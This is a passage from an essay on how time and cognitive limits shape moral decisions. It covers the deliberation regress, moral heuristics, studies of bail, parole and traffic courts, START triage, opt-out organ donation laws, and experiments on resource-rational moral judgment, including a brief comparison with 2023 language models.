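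Smith questions that last step. Suppose Jill has strong evidence, though not proof, that only the best act is right, so that she is 99.998 per cent sure that prescribing B is wrong. Zimmerman accepts that a conscientious doctor may still prescribe B, and Smith sees no reason why she may do so when she is 99.998 per cent sure it is wrong but not when she is certain. One alternative is to distinguish two kinds of "ought". Objectively, Jill ought to prescribe whichever of A and C will cure John, and subjectively, given what she believes, she ought to prescribe B. Zimmerman objects that she asked one question and got two answers. But she can act only on the subjective answer, because she does not know whether A or C is the cure.

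People who disagree about whether the doctor did wrong can still agree that nobody should blame her. Feldman uses two further doctors to show that blame does not depend on expected utility. One has been drinking, gives up on his calculations and hands over the first bottle he finds, which happens to be the best choice on his evidence. The other checks his figures twice, but a burst of solar radiation makes his calculator malfunction, and he prescribes a treatment that is not the best choice on his evidence, though it happens to cure the patient. The drunk doctor deserves blame and the careful one does not, so blame seems to depend on how people go about deciding. It also depends on whether they are responsible for their own limits. Howard-Snyder notes that ignorance is no excuse when it is one's own fault, so a doctor who skipped training that would have helped her spot the man by the window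 has a weaker excuse.

Arguments like these can establish what a person is excused from doing under a deadline and what she must still do, such as look round the room before choosing. Predicting whom a hurried doctor will choose, or whether haste makes her more likely to follow a rule, requires observing doctors or running experiments.

### Deciding how long to decide

One way to judge how much thinking time is reasonable for the doctor is to use what the statistician I. J. Good called "type II rationality", which means maximising expected utility after allowing for the time and effort that thinking takes. Type I rationality leaves out that time and effort.

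Suppose Jill's hospital has a record that shows which of drugs A and C is fatal. Reading it would raise her expected result from 75 to 100. Good proved in 1967 that free information never lowers the expected utility of an ideally rational chooser, so she should read the record if doing so involves no loss. If finding it takes an hour and the delay makes John's result 10 units worse, she should still look, because 90 is better than 75. If the delay makes his result 30 units worse, she should prescribe B at once.

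But Jill also needs time to estimate how much she loses by delaying. To decide whether to spend a minute on that estimate, she would have to estimate what the minute is worth, and so on without end. Lin, in *On the regress problem of deciding how to decide*, points out that in daily life people do stop at some point, and asks what makes it rational to stop there.

*Two paradoxes of bounded rationality* (Thorstad 2022) describes how economists and others have treated the regress as a series of ever larger decision problems. The first contains only ordinary options, such as prescribing A or B. The second adds ways of deliberating about those options, the third adds ways of choosing how to deliberate, and so on. Barton Lipman and others have shown that such a series can converge on a final problem that includes every option at every level. The agent should then do whatever is best in that problem.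 Philippe Mongin and others have looked for a level beyond which further deliberation about how to deliberate always leads to the same act.

Proofs of this kind show that the question can have a consistent answer, but they do not give the doctor a way to find it in three minutes. Thorstad adds that the time and computation needed to solve each problem grow quickly as the series goes on, while the benefit of solving it soon shrinks, so the later problems have little to do with a limited agent's situation.

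One practical solution is a fixed stopping rule, such as "after three minutes, start with whoever seems worst". Someone has to choose the rule, but they can choose it once, in advance, for many decisions. If a committee spends ten hours on a triage rule that doctors then use for 10,000 patients, it has spent 3.6 seconds per patient. The committee must also decide when to stop discussing, but it doesn't need to decide this carefully, because an extra hour adds only 0.36 seconds per patient.

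Learned habits also end the regress, because people can follow a habit without first deciding to. In a thesis on criminal law, Pi argues that when decisions take enough time and effort, people form rules of thumb. He proposes that the law should instil a habit of not considering whether a crime would be worthwhile. A habit explains why someone stops thinking, but it does not guarantee that they stop at a good point. A doctor who learned her habits on a quiet ward may think for too long when ten patients are waiting.

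The remaining proposal is to judge the policy instead of the act. Herbert Simon wrote that behaviour is procedurally rational "when it is the outcome of appropriate deliberation". On this view, the doctor's choice is rational if she reached it in a sensible way, even if she chose the wrong patient.

### Thorstad on limited inquirers

Thorstad thinks this proposal excuses too much. He imagines someone who will book the first hotel room that costs under $150, is within five miles, has three stars and offers breakfast. She turns down an excellent $100 room six miles away, then books a barely adequate one at the top of her price range. Her way of searching may be sensible, but it led her to book the worse room. The economist Frank Knight accepted that in such cases "the rational thing to do is to be irrational". Thorstad wants to avoid that paradox without calling the booking rational.

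He also uses the well-known puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, when it costs 5. They may be right to trust quick answers in general, since checking every one would take too much effort and any policy that checks fewer will let some mistakes through. But 10 cents is still an irrational answer, so a good policy does not make everything it produces rational.

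Thorstad therefore separately evaluates the act, the deliberation that led to it, and the choice of how to deliberate. He calls this "level separation". The doctor may have made a poor choice after deliberating well. Level separation also weakens the regress, since we can judge her three minutes of thought without first settling whether she thought well about how long to think. It is less helpful to the doctor herself, because the verdict on her act comes too late for her to use. Zimmerman's complaint about two kinds of "ought" could apply here too.

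Thorstad, in *Inquiry under bounds* (2024), responds to this kind of problem by focusing on how people should inquire rather than on what they should believe or intend. His theory is consequentialist, so a way of inquiring is valuable to the extent that it promotes good results, with accuracy counting in its favour and effort against it. *Inquiry under bounds (Part 5: Applying the account)* gives three reasons why it can be rational to use heuristics: they often give reasonably accurate answers for little effort, more complex methods may be beyond people's abilities, and simple rules are more accurate in some environments. The second reason relies on the principle that "ought" implies "can", since nobody can be required to use a method that is beyond them. Thorstad concludes that many irrational beliefs do not make the believer irrational, because only an irrational inquiry could have prevented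 them.

This approach also offers a way to deal with distant consequences like Feldman's future tyrant. In *Heuristics for clueless agents*, Thorstad and Mogensen (2020) accept that people often have no idea how everyday choices will affect the far future, but argue that they can still decide rationally.

Alexandra Peláez is one of two critics in Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction* who think Thorstad's theory leaves something out. She argues that an inquiry can go wrong by its own standards, whatever its practical value. Someone choosing a cereal who starts comparing scissors has failed at the inquiry, not just used their time badly. Thorstad replies that his view can allow for such standards, because what makes something a good inquiry of its kind is a different question from whether it is rational to pursue it.

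Z Quanbeck argues that Thorstad's consequentialism is too demanding to support his defence of people who seem biased. This is a serious worry. If rational inquiry has to be the best available, the doctor's three minutes of thought were irrational even if two and a half would have been only slightly better. To avoid this, she would have had to find the best length of inquiry before starting, which is as hard for her as finding the best patient. Thorstad could require only that her inquiry be good enough, but then he would have to say how good that is.

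## Moral rules of thumb in courts, hospitals and organ donation

Thorstad thinks relying on heuristics can be rational because they often give accurate answers for little effort. Whether moral heuristics do this depends on which ones people use and where. Researchers have studied this by observing courts, examining accident records and counting organ donors.

### Two accounts of moral heuristics

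The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2005) argues in *Fast, Frugal, and (Sometimes) Wrong* that people use heuristics in moral matters and that these lead to moral errors. He draws on the psychology of factual errors. Someone who does not know whether suicide or homicide kills more people may instead ask which comes to mind more easily. The easier question gives the wrong answer if murders get more attention in the news. Similarly, someone unsure whether an act is wrong may ask whether it resembles a familiar wrong, or what a trusted authority thinks of it.

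Rules such as "do not lie" and "do not back out of a commitment at the last minute" give good results in most cases. They give bad results when a lie would save a life, or when the person backing out has a child in hospital. Someone who sees the rule as a universal principle may follow it even then, and regard anyone who breaks it as a monster.

Death counts can show that someone is wrong about whether suicide or homicide is more common, but moral errors are harder to prove. A utilitarian may say that the rule against harming is only a heuristic for promoting welfare, and a deontologist may answer that utilitarianism is only a heuristic for doing what is right. Sunstein doubts that psychology can settle this disagreement. In *On Moral Intuitions and Moral Heuristics* (2005), he makes the narrower claim that people can recognise some moral errors without accepting any contentious moral view.

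One of the replies to him, *Cognitive heuristics and deontological rules* (2005), objects that people maintain deontological rules deliberately, even if the rules began as automatic emotional reactions. If so, someone who immediately refuses to push the man off the footbridge may have thought about the rule many times before, and her speed would not show that she had skipped the hard question.

In *Moral Satisficing* (2010), the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer gives simple rules a larger role and views them more favourably. (He uses "satisficing" for all reliance on heuristics, not only for taking the first acceptable option.) He argues that much moral behaviour comes from social rules that are not specifically moral, such as "do what most of your peers do". The same rule can lead to good conduct in one setting and bad conduct in another. Teenagers who copy their friends will take a public vow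 of sexual abstinence or have sex, depending on what their friends do. In a study he cites, American teenagers who had taken such a vow were as likely as others to have premarital sex, but less likely to use contraception when they did.

On this view, nobody can tell whether a rule is good without describing the environment where people use it. In *Environments That Make Us Smart*, Todd and Gigerenzer use the term "ecological rationality" for the study of how simple rules produce accurate decisions by using the way information is arranged in a particular environment.

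Sunstein and Gigerenzer agree that a rule can work in one place and fail in another, but they recommend different remedies. Sunstein wants people to ask whether the reason for a rule applies in the case before them, which takes time. Gigerenzer would often rather change the setting in which people decide. He also denies that more information and calculation reliably improve a decision, even for someone who has time for both.

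### How ignoring information can help

Suppose a hospital wants to predict how many days each patient will need a ventilator, so that it knows how many patients it can accept. Patients over 60 need 11 days on average and younger patients need 9, but the hospital does not know these averages. Each patient is equally likely to need four days more or four days fewer than the average for their age group. The hospital has records of two older patients and two younger ones.

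One planner uses everything in the records and predicts a separate average for each age group. If both of the older patients happened to recover quickly, which has a one in four chance, she predicts 7 days for every older patient. A second planner ignores age and uses the average of all four records. His predictions average 10 days, which is right for neither group, but one unusually fast or slow recovery has less effect on an average of four than on an average of two. The table gives the average squared error of each method.

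| Records per age group | Separate averages | One average for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 1 from bias + 4 from scatter = 5 |
| 8 | 2 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| 20 | 0.8 | 1 + 0.4 = 1.4 |

The first planner is overfitting, which means it treats chance patterns in a small sample as facts about patients in general. The hospital predicts better by ignoring age when it has fewer than eight records per group, but it should use age when it has more than eight.

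Gigerenzer's example is the economist Harry Markowitz, who won a Nobel Prize for a method of dividing money among investments. When Markowitz invested for his own retirement, he gave every investment an equal share. Later studies found that equal shares did better than his method, even when the method used ten years of stock prices. With 50 investments, it would need about 500 years of prices to do better than equal shares. Gigerenzer suggests by analogy that a moral calculation with many uncertain probabilities and values may do worse than a simple rule.

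The analogy works well when people have to estimate something from a few cases, but poorly when they can see what they need to know. For example, ignoring that a patient has stopped breathing does not improve a prediction. The analogy also has little to do with haste. The second planner did better because the hospital had few records, and he would still have done better if both planners had spent a month on the problem.

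Another of Gigerenzer's arguments does apply to people who run out of time. Economists have proved that when one condition for the best result cannot be met, meeting more of the other conditions may make things worse. Suppose two drugs do equal good, but the first has mild side effects and the second has severe ones. A doctor has time to read only the first leaflet, and she counts only the harms she has read about. She will choose the second drug, so she would have done better to toss a coin without reading either leaflet. But her mistake is to assume that the the second drug has no side effects because she hasn't read about any. Good's proof that free information never lowers expected utility still holds for a doctor who allows for what she has not read. A little extra thought is therefore risky mainly for people who forget how much they have left out.

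### Bail and traffic courts

English magistrates decide whether a defendant goes free until trial, and the law requires them to consider factors such as the seriousness of the offence, the defendant's record and the strength of the evidence. In *Psychological Models of Professional Decision Making* (2003), the psychologist Mandeep Dhami compared two models of the decisions made in several hundred bail hearings in two London courts. In the first, magistrates give every piece of information a weight and add up the weights. In the second, the "matching heuristic", they check a few cues in order and stop at the first that points to a punitive decision, meaning custody or conditions on bail.

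For one of the courts, the heuristic predicted a punitive decision if the prosecution had opposed bail or asked for conditions, or if an earlier court or the police had imposed custody or conditions. Otherwise, it predicted unconditional bail. In both courts, the heuristic predicted the decisions better than the model that weighed all the factors. Dhami concluded that the magistrates were "passing the buck" to the police, the prosecution and earlier courts.

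It would be a serious failing if magistrates followed the rule "do what the prosecutor asks", because a defendant is entitled to a court that makes up its own mind. But a rule can predict magistrates' decisions even if they don't use it. If prosecutors weigh the offence, the record and the evidence before they oppose bail, magistrates who carefully weigh the same things will usually agree with them, so the rule would predict their decisions very well.

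The comparison also favoured the heuristic, which could use whatever number of cues worked best, while its rival had to use them all. The psychologist Arndt Bröder pointed this out about an earlier study with the same design. In *On the complexity of traffic judges' decisions*, Leiser and Schatzberg (2008) let both models use the number of cues that worked best. They took 639 case files from two traffic judges in a large Israeli town and divided the sentences into a harsher and a milder half, so that guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. They fitted each model to half of the files, tested it on the other half, and did this 50 times.

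The two models predicted the sentences about equally well, so the study did not reproduce Dhami's result. But the heuristic used fewer than two cues on average, while the weighing model used at least six. Simple rules can evidently match complicated ones in describing what judges do. Even the better versions of the heuristic predicted only about 60 per cent of the sentences, so both models miss much of what influenced these judges.

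A rule can fit a judge's decisions and still be a bad rule. One of the two judges gave a harsher sentence to 89 per cent of the Arab defendants who did not appear in court, but to only 49 per cent of the Jewish defendants who did not appear. Among defendants who came to court, the figures were 46 and 45 per cent. There were few defendants, and their offences may have differed. But if the judge did follow a rule of this kind, a model that contained it would be counted as successful under Leiser and Schatzberg's method.

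The files also cannot show that lack of time produced the rule. Traffic judges have only a few minutes for each case, and they rarely learn whether a sentence did any good, so they have little chance to develop a better method. Both conditions held in every case in the files. To separate their effects, a researcher would need to study judges who sometimes had more time.

### Parole rulings across the day

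Parole boards seemed to offer a way to compare decisions made by fresh and tired judges. In *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (2011), Shai Danziger, Jonathan Levav and Liora Avnaim-Pesso analysed 1,112 rulings by eight Israeli judges on 50 days. The judges spent about six minutes on each case, and two food breaks divided their day into three sessions. They ruled in favour of about 65 per cent of prisoners at the start of a session and almost none by the end, and the share returned to about 65 per cent after a break. Danziger and colleagues suggested that repeated decisions had tired the judges, who then chose the easiest ruling, which was to leave the prisoner where he was.

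Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard replied in *Overlooked factors in the analysis of parole decisions* (2011) that the prisoners had not come before the board in random order, which would weaken this evidence. The board tried to finish all the cases from one prison before taking a break, and prisoners without a lawyer usually went last. About a third of the prisoners had no lawyer, and about 15 per cent of them succeeded, compared with 35 per cent of those who had one. This order alone would make the success rate fall from 35 per cent to 15 during a session, even if the judges never tired. It would not explain a fall from 65 per cent to almost zero, and Danziger and colleagues answered that the pattern remained when they allowed for legal representation.

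Andreas Glöckner proposed a further explanation in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited* (2016). Favourable rulings took about seven minutes and refusals about five. A judge with six minutes left before lunch may see that the next case will be long and take the break early. The cases heard just before a break would then be mostly short, and most short cases are refusals. Glöckner simulated judges who planned ahead like this and never got tired, and found a decline similar in size to the one in the Israeli data.

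Tired judges may still be harsher, but these rulings cannot show it because the cases were not heard in random order. The rulings also cannot show whether decisions late in a session were worse. Police records will eventually show whether a released prisoner committed another crime, but nobody learns what a prisoner who was refused release would have done. Bail decisions have the same problem, so even if judges clearly refused bail more often when tired, they might have been making either more mistakes or fewer.

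### Triage by a fixed rule

Some emergency services do not want their staff to deliberate at all about whom to treat first. In the 1980s, a fire department and a hospital in Newport Beach, California, devised a protocol called START, short for "simple triage and rapid treatment". Rescuers at a disaster use it to sort casualties, spending less than a minute on each:

1. Tell everyone who can walk to go to one spot. Their injuries count as minor.
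2. If someone is not breathing, open the airway. If breathing starts, that person needs immediate treatment. If it does not, move on, because the protocol classes the person as dead or beyond help.
3. Anyone who takes more than 30 breaths a minute needs immediate treatment.
4. So does anyone without a pulse at the wrist.
5. So does anyone who cannot follow a simple command. Everybody else can wait.

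With START, the doctor with ten patients examines each one briefly and does not have to compare them. The protocol leaves out most of what she could find out, such as who has children and who caused the crash. This saves time and keeps her from favouring a friend.

The people who wrote the protocol made its moral choices in advance. In an ordinary emergency room, a team might work for half an hour on a patient who had stopped breathing. Under START, the rescuer leaves that patient after a few seconds, on the assumption that the same half-hour would save more people elsewhere. This suits a disaster with too few rescuers, but on a quiet night it would cause needless deaths, the kind of misfire Sunstein has in mind. The remedy is a clear rule about when to start using the protocol.

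In *Does START Triage Work?* (2009), Christopher Kahn and colleagues assessed how rescuers had sorted 148 patients after a 2002 train collision in California. The researchers used hospital records to work out which category each patient should have been in. The rescuers had sorted 66 patients correctly, rated 79 as more urgent than they were, and rated 3 as less urgent. They had marked 22 patients for immediate treatment, including the only 2 who turned out to need it.

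Nearly all the errors were therefore in the same direction. Such caution does little harm when there are plenty of ambulances, but if there are only five, transporting 20 patients who could have waited may delay the 2 who could not. The records do not show whether doctors with more time would have sorted these patients better, because no such doctors examined them at the scene. Experiments on triage judgments can make such comparisons, but only with imaginary patients.

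### Organ donation and the default

Most Germans and Americans say they approve of organ donation, but few sign up as donors. In 2003 the behavioural scientists Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein argued that this is largely because of the law. Under an opt-in law, people are donors only if they register, while under an opt-out law everyone is a donor unless they register an objection. In the four European opt-in countries they studied, between 4 and 28 per cent of people had consented. In the seven opt-out countries, between 86 and almost 100 per cent had not objected.

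Johnson and Goldstein also asked 161 people online to imagine that they had just moved to a new state. If the form listed them as non-donors, 42 per cent chose to donate. If it listed them as donors, 82 per cent left it that way. If it listed them as neither, they had to choose, and 79 per cent agreed to donate.

Gigerenzer thinks that people in all these countries follow the same rule: "If there is a default, do nothing about it." He points out that the Netherlands sent 12 million letters about registration with almost no effect, and he argues that better defaults could save thousands of lives a year. Lack of time seems to have little to do with why people keep the default, since they have years to register, and those in the online experiment could change their answer with a click.

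However, consent saves lives only if donations follow. Johnson and Goldstein estimated that an opt-out law raised the number of deceased donors from 14.1 to 16.4 per million people, after allowing for differences in religion, education and transplant facilities. So a sixfold difference in consent went with only 16 per cent more donors, and even that increase could be due to other differences between the countries. A review of the evidence, *Does changing defaults save lives* (2019), calls presumed consent "one factor among many".

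*Opt-out defaults do not increase organ donation rates* (Dallacker, Appelius and colleagues, 2024) tracked donation in countries that switched to opt-out laws. Of the 39 countries it found with such laws, only five had usable records from before and after the switch: Argentina, Chile, Sweden, Uruguay and Wales. The odds of donation in these countries were already rising by about 2.7 per cent a year. The switch was associated with a 1.7 per cent drop in the odds, but the data were compatible with anything from a 6.6 per cent fall to a 3.5 per cent rise. All five researchers work at the Berlin institute where Gigerenzer wrote his paper.

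Living people can also give a kidney, and they may be less willing to do so if they think an opt-out law has ended the shortage. Güntürkün, Studte and colleagues (2025), in *Crowding-out effects of opt-out defaults*, compared six countries that switched to opt-out between 2000 and 2023 with 18 that kept opt-in. Per million people, switching was associated with 1.21 more deceased donors, though that increase may be due to chance, and 4.59 fewer living donors, a fall of 29 per cent. Three of the six countries switched in 2020 or 2021, when the pandemic was disrupting living donation in particular, so the estimated fall may be too large. But living donation also fell in the countries that had switched earlier, and in a survey, Austrians, who have an opt-out law, were more likely than Germans to think there were already enough organs.

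England switched to an opt-out law in May 2020, with similarly disappointing results. The consent rate under the new law was 61 per cent, when planners had expected 78, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *Evaluation of opt out legislation in England* (2023). *Trends in organ donation in England, Scotland and Wales* (O'Neill, Thomas and colleagues, 2024) compares the spring of 2019 with the spring of 2023. Consent fell from 68.3 to 63.2 per cent in England, from 63.0 to 60.5 in Scotland and from 63.6 to 56.3 in Wales. Wales had had its opt-out law since 2015, so a switch cannot explain the fall there, and whatever lowered consent in Wales may have lowered it in England too. The number of deceased donors in the United Kingdom has hardly changed, from 1,397 in 2021/22 to 1,429 in 2025/26 (NHS Blood and Transplant, *Organ Donation and Transplantation Activity Data*, 2026).

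Gigerenzer's rule explains donor registers better than actual donations, because in Britain the family makes the final decision, and a nurse asks them directly, so they cannot simply do nothing. NHS Blood and Transplant (2026) reports that in 2025/26 the law presumed the consent of 1,092 potential donors who had recorded no decision, and 602 of their families did not support donation. When families knew that their relative had wanted to donate, almost 90 per cent agreed. Some of this gap may arise because people who register tend to come from families that favour donation. But under an opt-out law, families also cannot tell whether a relative who never registered had agreed to donate or had never thought about it.

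## Resource-rational models of moral judgment and the experiments that test them

A doctor with three minutes cannot follow Sunstein's advice to ask, for every rule and every patient, whether the reason for the rule applies. She needs a way to tell when the question is worth her time. Researchers have used resource rationality to work out when it is, and have tested whether people think harder when the benefit justifies the time and effort.

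### What one more check is worth

Suppose the doctor is about to treat the first patient in the queue, following the rule "first come, first served". She could look at one more patient before she starts. The value of that computation is

(chance that the check reveals a better choice × gain from that choice) − cost of the check.

Suppose the check reduces the total benefit by 2 units, because everyone waits a little longer, and has a 0.2 chance of revealing a better choice. If the better choice would gain 20 units, the expected net benefit of checking is 0.2 × 20 − 2 = 2, so she should check. If it would gain only 5, the expected net benefit is 0.2 × 5 − 2 = −1, so she should follow the rule. At a gain of 10, the two options are equally good.

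If the check reveals nothing better, she still treats the first patient and has lost only the 2 units. Agrawal and Danks use this point in *Maxim Consequentialism for Bounded Agents* to say when someone should consider breaking a moral rule. Suppose breaking it is equally likely to do 40 units of good or 40 units of harm. Someone who breaks it without thinking gains nothing on average. Someone who first finds out which it will be, and breaks the rule only if that does good, gains 0.5 × 40 = 20 units on average. If finding out uses up the equivalent of 3 units of good, it is well worth doing. With only 4 units of good or harm at stake, the average gain is 2, which is less than the 3 units used, so the person should keep the rule without further thought. In one of their examples, a friend asks where his weapon is. Whether to consider lying is normally a close question, but lying is clearly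 worth considering if the friend is ill and seems likely to hurt someone.

Higher stakes therefore tend to justify more thought, but not always. If the patients are ten times as ill, a better choice may gain 50 units instead of 5, but the delay may also lose 20 units instead of 2. The expected net gain from the check is then 0.2 × 50 − 20 = −10, and the doctor should still follow the rule. If a patient has stopped breathing, she should act at once despite the very high stakes, because more thought would not change her choice. She can also go wrong by judging one step at a time. If two tests lose 2 units each and only both results together could change her mind, the first test looks like a waste even when the pair would gain far more than the 4 units lost.

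Agrawal and Danks think their approach answers two old objections to consequentialists who recommend rules. Critics say that such people must either keep a rule when they know that breaking it would do more good, or add exceptions until the rules are as hard to apply as a full calculation. Agrawal and Danks reply that people can keep rough rules and consider exceptions only when enough is at stake. (To avoid the regress of deliberation, they assume that people estimate this roughly, as experienced chess players do.)

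Agrawal and Danks's account works for someone who doesn't yet know what breaking the rule would do. But Agrawal and Danks also quote a case from the philosopher W. D. Ross in which the person does know. Keeping a promise would do 1,000 units of good and breaking it would do 1,001, and Ross thought it wrong to break a promise for so small a gain. On Agrawal and Danks's account, the person should break the promise, because they already know the outcomes and don't need to think any further. Limits on thinking can explain why people don't look for small gains, but not why they should turn down a gain they have already found.

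Limited thinking can also push people towards a particular answer. In Agrawal and Danks's model, people judge a risk by imagining a few possible outcomes. Someone considering Russian roulette, with one bullet in six chambers, might imagine ten rounds. If each imagined round has the true one-in-six chance of death, there is a 16 per cent chance that they imagine no deaths and play for the thrill. They would have to imagine 51 rounds to be 99.99 per cent sure of refusing. People with little time therefore do better if they imagine disasters more often than disasters happen.

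Agrawal and Danks state that with the right bias, one imagined round is enough. But their formula weights each outcome by its probability times its distance from the gamble's average value. In a gamble with only two outcomes, this always makes them equally likely to come to mind, so the person would need 14 rounds, though one is enough if the distance is measured from zero. Fourteen is still far fewer than 51, and the model offers a possible reason for limited agents to hold firmly to prohibitions on acts that are usually harmless and occasionally disastrous.

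Agrawal and Danks explain disapproval of incest in a similar way. In a story by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, a brother and sister sleep together once, use two forms of contraception and are glad they did it. Most people still condemn them. Agrawal and Danks argue that working out whether this case is an exception is not worth the effort. However, Haidt's participants kept condemning the siblings even after interviewers had made them think about the case by pressing them for reasons.

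### Agreement as the ideal

Agrawal and Danks measure gains by the total good an act does, but add that others could use a different standard. Levine, Chater and colleagues (2024) use agreement as the standard in *Resource-rational contractualism*. They start from the idea that morality helps people with conflicting interests find arrangements that benefit them all. Ideally, everyone affected by a decision would meet and negotiate.

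To describe what rational negotiators would agree to, Levine and colleagues use a solution proposed by the mathematician John Nash. It picks the arrangement that makes the product of everyone's gains as large as possible, measuring each person's gain from what they would have without a deal. Suppose two people must divide ten tokens, each worth $1 to the first person and $2 to the second. Giving all ten to the second person produces the largest total, $20, but the product is 0 × 20 = 0, and the first person has no reason to agree. If each gets five, they gain $5 and $10. The total is only $15, but the product is 50, which is the highest possible. (Four tokens and six would give 4 × 12 = 48.)

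The doctor cannot hold a meeting every time she chooses a patient. Levine and colleagues describe two ways to save effort. Instead of holding a negotiation, people can imagine one or reuse the result of an earlier one. They can also settle more than one case at a time by agreeing on a rule or on how much each person's welfare should count. Combining these options gives nine methods, which the table illustrates mostly with the doctor's queue.

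| | This case only | How much each person's welfare counts | A rule for many cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Real negotiation** | The ten patients agree on an order | A health agency negotiates how to share out its budget | Fishers agree on limits to their catch |
| **Imagined negotiation** | Would the first patient let a sicker one go ahead? | Would this patient feel that I cared enough about him? | What if every doctor did this? |
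| **Earlier agreement** | Do what patients accepted last week | Add up the benefits, using weights people already accept | Take whoever came first |

Negotiating about a single case takes the most time and computation and comes closest to the ideal, while following a stored rule takes the least and is the least accurate. On this theory, someone who adds up welfare and someone who keeps to a rule are both looking for what people would agree to, whereas in the dual-process model the two ways of thinking compete.

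Levine and colleagues predict that people will turn to more demanding methods when a case is unusual, when the stakes are high, or when they suspect that a new negotiation would suit them better than the existing rule. In the last case, the extra thought may not benefit anyone else. Agrawal and Danks point out that when people divide money with a stranger who has no say, they tend to give away a smaller share of larger sums. If this happens because larger sums make people think more, the extra thought benefits them at the stranger's expense.

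### Painting the neighbour's house blue

Virtual bargaining means imagining a negotiation about the case at hand. *Virtual bargaining* (Misyak and Chater, 2014) proposed it to explain how people coordinate when they cannot talk. Suppose two players must each choose A or B. If both choose A, the first gets 10 points and the second gets 9. If both choose B, the first gets 1 and the second gets 11. If their choices differ, they get nothing. Both matching pairs are Nash equilibria, so standard game theory does not settle which one to play. But if the players could talk, the first would never agree to B, so both can work out that they should choose A.

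The same reasoning is common in medicine, where a doctor may operate on an unconscious crash victim because the victim would presumably consent if he could.

Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024), in *When rules are over-ruled*, tested whether people use virtual bargaining to decide when a rule may be broken. In their story, a rich stranger offers a man, Hank, money to do something to his neighbour's property. The researchers told each of 360 participants about one offer, between $100 and $1 million, or about a threat to kill Hank's son if he refused. Participants judged ten acts, from painting the neighbour's mailbox blue to demolishing his house. Another 100 people said how much money an owner would want for putting up with each act.

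Participants approved more often when the stranger offered more and when the owner would want less. Someone who applied only the rule against touching other people's property would ignore the offer. But about 60 per cent of participants rejected every act they were asked about, so the pattern comes from a minority.

A person who adds up welfare would also approve more often of larger offers, so the researchers asked how much of the money Hank should give his neighbour. They expected people who imagine a negotiation to suggest an even split, or enough to repair the damage. But they note that someone maximizing total welfare might also suggest an even split, because an extra dollar usually does more good for whoever has less money.

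Trujillo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Resource-Rational Virtual Bargaining for Moral Judgment*, tested whether individuals change their method when the stakes rise. They gave people a case that could be judged by a standard rule or by virtual bargaining. They then fitted a probabilistic model, which gives the probability of each answer under each method, to find the method that best accounted for each person's answers. About a third of the participants followed the rule when the stakes were low and bargained when the stakes were high. Another third always followed the rule, and the remaining third always bargained.

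An average would hide these differences. If the bargainers approve of breaking the rule and the rule-followers do not, raising the stakes increases approval from one third to two thirds. It looks as though people in general have become more permissive, but only one in three has changed their judgment.

Trujillo and colleagues also tried a model in which people think harder when less is at stake. It did not fit the data, but it could have, so this was a real test. It is less clear how to explain the people who never switched. Some may find bargaining so easy that they always do it, and others so hard that they never do. To check this, researchers would have to measure separately how hard each person finds bargaining. Otherwise, they could make the theory fit any mixture of answers by choosing difficulty levels to match.

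### Raising the stakes

In *Resource-rational moral judgment*, Wu, Ren and colleagues (2024) ran a similar test with 200 people recruited online, 50 in each of four groups. Two groups read about a doctor at an urgent care centre with a line of ten patients, and saw each patient's symptoms, their severity and how long the patient had waited. The symptoms ranged from low to medium severity in the low-stakes version and from medium to high in the high-stakes version. The first person in line was never the most seriously ill, so taking patients in order of arrival always meant making a sicker patient wait.

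The other two groups read that a stranger had offered Hank either $50,000 or $5 million to paint ten neighbours' front doors blue. Each participant rated how acceptable it would be to follow the usual rule and how acceptable it would be to break it, from 1 (very unacceptable) to 7 (very acceptable).

| Action | Low stakes | High stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Treat the first patient in line | 5.6 | 4.0 |
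| Treat someone else first | 4.2 | 5.4 |
| Turn the stranger away | 6.4 | 5.9 |
| Paint the doors | 4.4 | 5.3 |

All four differences were in the direction Wu and colleagues had predicted and were statistically significant, though the difference for turning the stranger away was only barely so. When asked whom the doctor should treat first, more people chose a sicker patient in the high-stakes version. When asked how much Hank should pay his neighbours if he accepted, many people in the $5 million group gave them half. Answers in the $50,000 group did not cluster at half, and more of them were small payments that would roughly cover the damage.

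Wu and colleagues conclude that people use more demanding ways of thinking when more is at stake, but they did not measure effort. They also did not set time limits or encourage anyone to think for longer, and they leave such tests to future work. Their participants may have thought equally hard in both versions and reached different answers because the cases differed.

Threshold deontology, a moral view that Wu and colleagues describe, would produce this pattern. It holds that people should keep to a rule until the consequences of doing so become bad enough, and then weigh the consequences. Someone with this view could accept first come, first served for patients with minor complaints and reject it for patients in danger, with the same amount of thought each time. Wu and colleagues kept the difference in severity between the first patient and the sickest one the same in both versions, but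 the same difference can matter much more near the top of the scale, where waiting may kill someone.

The property case has a similar problem. Suppose Hank plans to split half the money equally among the ten neighbours, giving each $2,500 in one version and $250,000 in the other. A participant might guess that 95 per cent of people would accept the smaller sum and 99.9 per cent the larger. The probability that all ten neighbours agree would then be about 60 per cent in the first version and 99 per cent in the second. This participant would find painting the doors more acceptable for $5 million, despite doing the same virtual bargaining in both versions. The results of Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues also suggest that the size of the offer matters to people who are already bargaining. The peak at an even split doesn't show that people had started to bargain either, because a concern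 for total welfare could also produce it.

The questions may also have reduced any difference in effort. Every participant had read all ten patients' symptoms before answering and had to rate the option of breaking the rule. A doctor who follows a rule to save time would do neither.

Wu and colleagues asked three language models from 2023 the same questions, though the results are now mainly of historical interest. GPT-3.5 often misunderstood the stories or refused to give a rating. Mixtral 8x7B's ratings for treating the first patient stayed at about 2, indicating disapproval, whatever the stakes. GPT-4's ratings rose from 3.4 to 4.8 for treating someone else first, much as people's did, but when asked whom to treat, it always named the first patient in line.

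The researchers told GPT-4 to answer with a single number, so it could not reason for longer when more was at stake. Its ratings therefore show that higher stakes can change a judgment without extra reasoning at the time, though GPT-4 may have learned this pattern from text by people who had thought harder about serious cases.

A better test would keep the stakes the same and vary how much work it takes to find a reason to break the rule. For example, half the participants could see at a glance who is sickest, while the others would have to open ten files to find out. If people follow rules to save effort, those who have to open the files should be more willing to take the first in line. If people follow a rule until the consequences are bad enough, and both groups know the stakes, the extra work should make little difference to what they think is right.

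### Learning which rules to trust

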